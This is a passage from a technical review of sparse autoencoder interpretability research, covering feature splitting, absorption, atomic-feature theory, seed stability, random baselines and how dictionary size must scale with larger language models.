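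Whether this gets out of hand depends on two rates. Suppose that the $i$th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

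For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common concept was a curve, yet with β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

They do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, and their own experiments give some reason to doubt it. Their circle had a fixed radius, so the concept always appeared at the same strength. When strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension, one for each direction. If thousands of features tiled one curve, many would also point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries they examined, at most about a hundred features had a neighbor with a similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they studied more closely, all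 of those neighbors had stopped firing.

A milder form of tiling occurs in a real model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In most of them, some year features fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, different features covered different days. The SAEs used far more features than the dimensions of these shapes require, and many of the features overlapped. The model also seems to use the shapes, since its predictions changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday". They argue that only the whole group of features represents the concept, which would explain why steering a single feature often works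 badly.

### The theory of atomic features

If splitting goes on indefinitely, features might be little more than a product of the chosen dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list of features underlies the dictionaries. They assume that a model builds every representation from at most $K$ features on this list, which they call atomic, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe all the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ features each. A shorter list would need at least twice as many features for some texts.

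No real SAE is large enough to contain the whole list. According to their recovery principle, a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common atomic features, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones, provided that it may use a suitable number of features per text. They derive three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
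- A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and the narrow ones beneath them, so a broad feature that splits should eventually return.

They tested these on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, for uses such as search. The features in these dictionaries therefore describe whole texts, whereas those in the SAEs discussed so far describe single tokens partway through a language model.

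About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. Peng and colleagues counted two features as a match if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, which is loose enough to count a split feature as having survived. In the San Francisco example above, the general direction and the narrow Alcatraz one have a similarity of 0.87. They also matched features by how similarly they fire across about 90 million texts. This test is harder for a narrow fragment of a broad feature to pass, and 60% to 66% of features still had matches in all five larger dictionaries.

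Persistence was lower, at 39% to 49%, for dictionaries of 32,768 features. Size isn't the only reason, since two dictionaries of that size for the Gemini model matched on only 55% of their features when trained on the same data from different random starting points.

For the second prediction, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%, so the shared features are unlikely to reflect only similarities between the collections.

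The clearest example for the third prediction is a feature for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the broad feature fired:

| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these words in place of the broad feature. In the dictionary with 131,072, the narrow features were still there, and the broad one had returned. Across tests on word beginnings, geography and species, the best matches for both broad and narrow categories were, on average, in the two largest dictionaries.

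However, the larger dictionaries also used more features per text, with 128 in the two largest and 32 in the smallest. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the broad "a" feature no longer disappeared. In this example, splitting seems to have resulted mainly from allowing too few active features.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Dorrell's proof that a general feature and its special cases cannot coexist need not contradict the third prediction, because the two theories concern different training rules. Dorrell studies a penalty on total strength, which is always lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Peng and colleagues study a cap on the number of active features, so using another feature adds no penalty until the cap is reached. Separate features also need less room in the dictionary when concepts combine freely, since six features for three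 colors and three shapes can describe all nine combinations.

The two theories agree about Claude, whose dictionaries had a strength penalty. Peng and colleagues call the San Francisco features "molecules", meaning mixtures of a shared city direction and something more specific, and think Anthropic's penalty was too strict. They inferred this from their theory and did not test it on Claude.

Peng and colleagues disagree more seriously with Leask and colleagues about whether a definitive list of features exists. The GPT-2 dictionaries behind the meta-SAE result ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but all of them used only about 35 to 44 active features. According to the atomic theory, so few active features should produce mixtures, so finding mixtures does not refute the theory. The tests on embedding models do not settle whether such a list exists either, because features could persist without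 being the units that the model computes with. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as an obvious next place to test the theory.

Peng and colleagues argue that several atomic features can produce a curve if their strengths vary together, and they reproduce the curves for dates and colors from small sets of features. Bhalla and colleagues would treat the curve itself as the basic unit. Both descriptions can fit the same activations, and under either, a single feature for "Tuesday" or for a shade of blue is only part of what the model represents.

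### Which feature is the San Francisco feature?

Someone who watched only one of the eleven San Francisco features in Claude's largest dictionary would miss texts about other parts of the city. "The San Francisco feature" is therefore shorthand for a feature in a dictionary with a particular size and sparsity setting. The case for calling a feature the model's own concept would be stronger if it reappeared in larger dictionaries and in ones trained on other texts, and fired on the same inputs each time. Without such checks, it is safer to look at the whole group of related features, particularly because a broad feature can keep its label but stop firing on some of its special cases. This is called absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent it by training nested dictionaries together.

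Splitting also complicates comparisons that use the same dictionary size for every model. If a larger model represents more concepts, its dictionary may split them less finely, making its features look more general than a small model's even if both models represent the shared concepts in the same way. A trend toward abstraction that appears at only one dictionary size could come from this difference in splitting alone.

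## Do larger dictionaries give more trustworthy features?

A trustworthy feature fires whenever what its label describes is present, and it reflects the model rather than an accident of SAE training. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and their features are easier to label. But their general features also fail to fire more often in cases their labels cover.

### A feature with holes in it

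Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling because it is easy to list the words on which a feature should fire. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and looked at the features active on the word. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen property from the model's activations.

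One Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features has a feature that fires on tokens beginning with S. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, a feature for "short", "SHORT" and other variants fires. This feature's direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

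Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other feature did. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first took out the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe's. The information about the first letter had moved into the "short" feature, which is why they call this "feature absorption".

Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption because it is easier to notice. Another dictionary, for example, has separate features for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and tokens that begin with a capital "L", and the two are clearly related. With absorption, the general feature keeps its label but fails to fire on scattered tokens that fit it.

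The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for whatever else is particular to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The second never occurs without the first. Now let the "short" feature take over a share $\delta$ of the first direction, while the general feature's strength on "short" drops to $1-\delta$. The rebuilt activation is

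$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 1\cdot(\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

which is exactly right for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of tokens are "short" and a share $q$ are other words with an S, the average total strength is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general feature does not activate at all on "short". The proof includes only strengths. The loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet also includes the length of each direction, which makes the reduction smaller but does not eliminate it, as with the combined Alcatraz feature.

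An SAE trained on artificial data behaved as the formula predicts. It recovered all four properties when they occurred independently. When a specific property occurred only alongside a more general one, the general property's feature did not fire on cases that had both. When the general property varied in strength, or the specific one sometimes appeared alone, the general feature still fired on most of the shared cases, but more weakly, so an alarm with a fixed threshold could miss those too.

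An automatic label doesn't reveal these gaps, because it is based on the texts where the feature fires. Those texts all contain a word that starts with S, so the label "starts with S" fits them. A researcher can find the gaps in a spelling feature by checking it against a word list, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to deceive someone. Abstract features are probably the most likely to have such gaps, since a general concept includes more specific ones, and features for those could fire in place of the general feature.

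Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They consider their count conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

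### Which scores improve with size

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test SAEs on more than reconstruction. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features.

| Test | Change as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|
| Can a language model predict from the label where a feature fires? | Improves |
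| How well does the model predict text from the rebuilt activations? | Improves |
| How often do specific features absorb general ones? | Worsens, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Can one remove a concept by switching off a few features? | Worsens for most types, but generally improves for Matryoshka SAEs |

The last test starts from a classifier that is supposed to recognize professions but has also learned to rely on gender, because the two coincide in its training data. The researchers set the features most related to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. If a larger dictionary spreads gender over more features, setting 20 to zero leaves more of it behind. But larger dictionaries still did worse when more features were set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and absorption are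 the cause.

Some of the decline might come from how the SAEs were trained. All of them were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries had to learn many more features from the same data. In dictionaries of 16,000 features, many scores were close to their final values after a tenth of the training, which suggests that more text would not change them much. But the largest dictionaries may need more training, and the researchers say it may be worthwhile.

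The benchmark's scores are also hard to compare across model sizes. In Pythia-160M, the tests that rely on labeled concepts gave substantially different patterns than in larger models, and Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing a concept. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. A lower score in a small model could therefore come from the model, the dictionary or both.

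### Do features fire on texts like their own?

Absorption tests need a concept with known instances. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) remove this requirement in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and have it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The procedure uses no label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

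In one layer of Gemma 2, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94, depending on L0, in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Absorption could explain this drop, because it leaves gaps in what a feature covers, and those gaps would lower the score. Splitting alone would not obviously do so, because if a feature narrows from San Francisco to Alcatraz, its example texts and the new texts used to test it narrow as well.

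To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, people compared texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

A more serious problem is that the study excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. The result therefore applies to fairly common features that need little context, and the rest could be better or worse.

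Most features that passed the filter fired on more than half of the new texts. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9, and only 82 of these (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts. However, a user can't identify those 82 from the label score.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, try to keep general features intact while the dictionary grows. The first few thousand features form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it. If $\mathbf{r}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from only the first $m$ features, training minimizes

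$$\text{average of } \Big(c_1\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_{m_1}\|^2 + c_2\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_{m_2}\|^2 + \dots\Big)$$

along with the usual constraint on sparsity. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on set how much each dictionary counts. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used three nested sizes: 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for an initial S but none for "short". If the S feature did not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would fail to represent the word's first letter, and the first term of the loss would rise. Two features inside the same small dictionary can still absorb each other, so the method reduces the incentive for absorption but does not remove it.

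In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight tests, including absorption and concept removal, at L0 values between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than other types. They also reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best ordinary SAEs with the same L0. In Peter and Søgaard's experiments, however, Matryoshka SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs at every size compared. These experiments used an early layer and a tenth as much training text, so the two results may not conflict. Each training step took about 1.25 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. Peter and Søgaard also found that an ordinary SAE cut down to its most important features was easier to interpret than a Matryoshka SAE.

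Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in all seven SAE types they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs.

### Would another training run find the same features?

A feature could fire reliably on everything its label covers and still be an artifact of how the SAE was trained. An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If training recovers the features the model uses, a different seed should produce the same ones.

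Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features across two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights and directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features with a dictionary of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% with a dictionary of about 131,000 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

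The second case used both a larger model and a larger dictionary, so the difference cannot be attributed to model size. On Pythia alone, agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, but rose with longer training.

Features without a counterpart in the other SAE tended to have worse labels, but some had excellent ones. For example, the label for a feature that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to decompose the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

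The best reply to these figures is that the features that fail to reappear matter much less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This unstable group fires less than half as often as the stable one, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate. Reconstruction and text prediction still suffered far less than when they removed stable features.

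The unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, against 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. This is encouraging for research on abstraction, because the features that vary between runs mostly respond to fragments of words, capitals and punctuation.

Even the unstable features are not pure noise, because together they cover nearly the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues think that SAEs often find the same subspace but split it into different directions, much as the same plane can be drawn with different axes. They showed that this can happen by training SAEs on artificial data. Features spread over the whole space reappeared almost every time, but features confined to a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.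 They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

How the SAE enforces sparsity makes a large difference to feature stability. With a penalty on activation strength, 81% of the GPT-2 features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar L0. Training several SAEs, collecting the features that recur, and starting a new SAE from those gave more stable features with nearly the same reconstruction, but required many extra training runs.

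Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to find stable features with less compute. They trained three SAEs of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m for each of three sparsity settings. About 64% of features appeared in all three SAEs when 64 were active per token, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most features never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. So although raising L0 reduces absorption, it also makes the dictionary depend more on the seed.

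The best single predictor of stability was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbors tended to be more stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure ranked the stable one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61% for how often a feature fires. The researchers had expected closer neighbors to make features less stable, reasoning that a crowded region leaves training more freedom to arrange features differently.

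The matches between runs seem real, rather than a result of crowded features having more chances to resemble something in another run. Lim and colleagues compared where matched features fire and found that their strengths had a typical correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the next most similar feature had almost none. A set of close relatives such as the eleven San Francisco features would count as crowded, which suggests that features produced by splitting aren't necessarily accidents of one training run. But the largest model in the study has only 410 million parameters, and all runs used the text in the same order, which probably increases their agreement.

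### How well does a random dictionary do?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each SAE also had 3,200 features, enough to represent every true feature. All four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

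The researchers then trained SAEs on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 while preventing parts of them from learning. One version kept every feature's direction at its random starting value. Another froze the random encoder weights, which largely determine where each feature fires. A third let the directions change but kept their similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or higher.

| Version of the SAE | Variation captured | Editing score |
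|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. (The first column of numbers is for JumpReLU SAEs and the second for a variant of TopK.)

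Labels for the versions with nearly random directions scored almost as well as labels for fully trained ones, averaging 0.88 and 0.90. Some features in the restricted SAEs even had abstract labels, such as words for kindness and other good traits in people. Another test picks the one feature that best detects a given concept. Directions fixed at random did as well on it as trained ones, at 0.70, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck.

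These results are less damaging than they first appear. The version that comes closest to full training is also the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The strictly fixed versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. In the version with fixed directions, the encoder still learned when each feature should fire.

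Comparing runs with different seeds would also expose a dictionary of fixed random directions, since hardly any of them would reach a similarity of 0.7 with a direction from another run. Trained SAEs have far more matching directions between runs, even in the Llama 3 case. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method. An SAE's scores would be evidence that it had found the model's features only if it beat these baselines by a wide margin.

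### Features in a model that has learned nothing

Randomizing the language model instead of the SAE gives another baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights, labeled 100 features from each SAE, and had a language model use the labels to judge which tokens activate each feature.

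Scores were similar for the trained and random versions of the largest model, but in the smallest model the random versions scored lower. The test does measure something, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random starting activation. But a random network that treats each word consistently still provides something to label, since a feature can respond to a single word.

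Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature fired on a single token or on many. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. This is only a rough sign of abstraction, because a feature for punctuation marks also fires on several tokens, but it reveals an effect of training that did not appear in the label scores. Agreement between seeds also reveals an effect of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they randomized GPT-2, even though the labels could still score well.

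Label scores also rose with model size, in both random and trained models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the SAEs caused this, because they used larger SAEs for larger models, and a larger SAE's features may be more specific and easier to describe. A higher label score in a larger model is therefore evidence of more abstract concepts only if the score rises more than it does in a random model of the same size with an equally large dictionary.

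## How large a dictionary does a larger model need?

Absorption, stability and label scores concern only the features a dictionary contains, so they don't measure how much of the model it leaves out. Even Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary lacks features for about 40% of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all. A larger model presumably knows more such details, so it may need a larger dictionary for the same coverage.

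### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues studied what determines whether a concept gets its own feature. They gave Claude short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

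A concept's frequency in the training data mattered most. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. That is roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, once in 2.7 million for the middle one and once in 12 million for the largest. An element that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a feature only in the largest. The thresholds were similar across the four categories.

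By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 80 times as many working features as Claude's largest dictionary has. If 65% of the features never fired, as in Claude's dictionary, the total would have to be almost 3 billion.

The rule makes sense if common concepts get features first. Michaud and colleagues show that this order is optimal when each concept is a single direction, because a feature for a common concept reduces error on more of the data. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern in language, the thousandth most frequent item occurs a thousandth as often as the most frequent one. A dictionary ten times as large would then reach concepts ten times as rare. Peter and Søgaard found roughly this pattern in how often features fire in dictionaries for Gemma 2. Frequency was inversely proportional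 to rank raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.2, and it fell faster still among the rarest features. With a power of 1.2, reaching the once-in-a-billion concept would take about 480 million working features instead of a billion, so the estimate is good only to within about a factor of two.

There are two other reasons for caution. The dictionaries' training data closely resembled Claude's own, so the frequencies that matter could be those in either dataset. And a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, though a search of the feature labels for New York City would find nothing.

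### How much training would that take?

If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so 80 times as many features would take about 6,400 times the compute.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it consisted of repeated activations. Reconstruction showed no noticeable improvement beyond 20 to 40 million distinct activations with about 16,000 features, and beyond 160 to 320 million with about 128,000. In both cases, that is between 1,200 and 2,500 distinct activations per feature. If that ratio held for a billion features,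 thousands of times more than they tested, the SAE would need more than a trillion distinct activations.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had earlier reported a slower increase. The number of tokens an SAE for GPT-4 needs before it stops improving grew as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so a dictionary ten times as large would need only about 4.5 times as many tokens. They say the pattern must break down eventually, because each feature would get less and less data to learn from.

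### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues also worked out how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the share of variation that an SAE misses. With 50 features active per token, their formula becomes

$$\text{share missed} \approx 1.68\,F^{-0.181} + 0.19$$

where $F$ is the dictionary size. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second stays the same.

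| Dictionary size | Error that more features can remove | Error that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Each row has 16 times as many features as the one before, and the error in the second column is about 40% lower. Extended to a billion features, the formula still gives a total error of 0.23. A dictionary large enough for once-in-a-billion concepts would therefore reconstruct the activations only slightly better than one with 16 million features.

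Allowing more active features lowers the fixed part of the error and makes the rest fall faster, but it also makes each token's description longer. Gao and colleagues had not expected a fixed part. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. Koriagin and colleagues also found a fixed part for Llama 3.1. With 32 active features, their formula implies that even an unlimited dictionary trained on unlimited data would miss about 24% of the variation in the activations.

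The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features never fired, compared with 65% in Claude's largest dictionary. This was mainly because they initialized the encoder differently and added a training term that trains silent features to reduce the remaining error. Their SAE probably had slightly more working features than Claude's largest dictionary, despite being half the size.

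To see how much of GPT-4's ability the features preserve, the researchers replaced the activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By another common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, but that measure uses setting the whole activation to zero as its baseline, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with training compute is a better measure of what the features miss. The researchers also say that many of the features, especially in GPT-4, do not yet each stand for one thing.

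### Larger models at the same dictionary size

Gao and colleagues then compared several models that share GPT-4's design and training but differ in size. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Part of this may come from holding the number of active features at 32. If a larger model represents more things about each token, the same 32 features will cover a smaller share of them. The comparison therefore shows that larger models are harder to describe with the same number of active features, but it doesn't necessarily show that they use more concepts overall.

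Koriagin and colleagues provide a more recent check, although they were studying training data, not model size. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on middle layers of three Qwen3 models, each with the same amount of training. The SAE captured 79.6% of the variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. These are single training runs, but the lower figure for the larger model agrees with the GPT-4 result.

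In their Llama results, going from 32,000 to 128,000 features raised the variation captured by 3.9 percentage points. If the larger Qwen model responds in roughly the same way, a dictionary four times as large would not close the 5.3-point gap, although the model has less than five times as many parameters as the smaller one.

There is less evidence that error falls more slowly in larger models. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analyzed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. At the depth Gao and colleagues used, the exponent in both models was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181. Even a difference that small matters a great deal, because halving the removable error takes a dictionary about 46 times as large at an exponent of 0.181 and almost 100 times as large at 0.151. The larger dictionaries in this collection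 also had different amounts of training, which could affect the exponents.

Zaher and colleagues also found that the exponent varies a lot within each model. It was low in the middle layers, where the activations seem to lie on more curved surfaces that flat directions describe badly. Comparing a middle layer of one model with a late layer of another could therefore make a difference between layers look like an effect of model size.

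### ScopeSAE's feature counts

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like direct evidence that larger models contain more features. Their method selects, for each token, the layer whose activation matters most for the model's next prediction, then trains a single SAE on the selected activations. In four models, they found from 433 interpretable features in the smallest to 14,022 in the largest. They conclude that larger models contain more parts that an SAE can separate.

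However, they made each dictionary eight times as large as the model's activations are long, so the larger models also got larger dictionaries.

| Model | Dictionary size | Active per token | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
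| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The count rises 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest because the dictionary grows about 4.6-fold and the share of features that qualify rises about sevenfold. However, nearly all of the rise in the share depends on the smallest Qwen model. Between the two Llama models, the count grows 2.6-fold while the dictionary doubles, and the share increases only from 32% to 43%.

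The 6% is also hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its strength exceeds 15 in at least four contexts in 10 million tokens, without checking whether those contexts have anything in common. They did have GPT-4o rate how consistent features are, but only for samples of 100. In the smallest model, 99.9% of the features fired at least once, so most of them failed because their strength exceeded 15 in too few contexts or in none.

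A strength of 15 may not mean the same thing in every model. The method rescales each activation to a length equal to the square root of its number of entries, about 30 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. To reach 15, one feature would have to supply half of that length in the smallest model, but less than a quarter in the largest. The larger models also divide the length among more active features, which tends to make 15 harder for each one to reach, so it isn't clear how much the threshold favors these models.

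The count also depends on the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary TopK SAE with the same dictionary size yielded 2,916 features by the same rule, compared with ScopeSAE's 5,319. Training on three times as many tokens raised ScopeSAE's count on the same model by only 5%. A better test of the effect of model size would use one dictionary size for all four models and a threshold that adjusts to the length of their activations.

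### Can the dictionary keep up?

The unnamed share of a model could mean the variation an SAE misses or the concepts that have no feature. In both the GPT-4 and Qwen3 comparisons, the missed variation grows with model size when the dictionary size is fixed. It grows slightly more when compute is fixed instead, because larger models have longer activation vectors, so each feature takes more compute to train.

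Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that making the dictionary proportional to the activation length does not solve this. The error rose from 0.17 to 0.21 between the two Qwen models and from 0.24 to 0.30 between the two Llama models, even though the larger model in each pair had a larger dictionary and more active features. All four SAEs were trained on the same 100 million tokens, so compute grew with the dictionary size multiplied by the activation length. For Qwen, compute grew 16-fold, slightly more than the number of parameters, yet the error still rose. For Llama, compute grew only fourfold, while the number of parameters grew about eightfold. Their method also tends to discard parts of the activation that matter little for the next prediction, so an ordinary SAE's error might change differently.

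A hypothetical example shows why increasing compute in proportion to the number of concepts may not be enough. Suppose a model represents a billion concepts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and the most common ones each get one feature. Suppose a larger model represents ten times as many concepts. Ten times the compute would train only about three times as many features, because the training data has to grow along with the dictionary.

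| Concepts in the model | Working features | Concepts without a feature | Occurrences without a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 million | 98.8% | 21% |
| 10 billion | 12 million (same dictionary size) | 99.9% | 28% |
| 10 billion | 38 million (10 times the compute) | 99.6% | 24% |
| 10 billion | 120 million (100 times the compute) | 98.8% | 19% |

The last column weights each concept by how often it occurs, so its values are far lower than those in the column before it. Both shares grow if the dictionary stays the same, and they still grow, but by less, with ten times the compute. To keep the share of unnamed concepts constant, the dictionary must grow as fast as the number of concepts, which takes a hundred times the compute. Nobody knows how the number of concepts depends on a model's size, so the example doesn't show how fast SAE compute would need to grow for real models.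 If the number of concepts grew only with the square root of model size, increasing compute in proportion to model size would be enough to keep that share constant.

On current evidence, the share of a model's concepts that its dictionary leaves unnamed grows with model size when SAE compute is fixed. It probably also grows, but more slowly, when SAE compute increases in proportion to model size. This affects comparisons across the Gemma 3 models, because their dictionaries come in the same sizes for every model and so probably describe the smallest model more completely than the largest. The concepts missing from the largest model's dictionaries are likely to be its rarer ones.

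## Are features more abstract in the larger models of one family?

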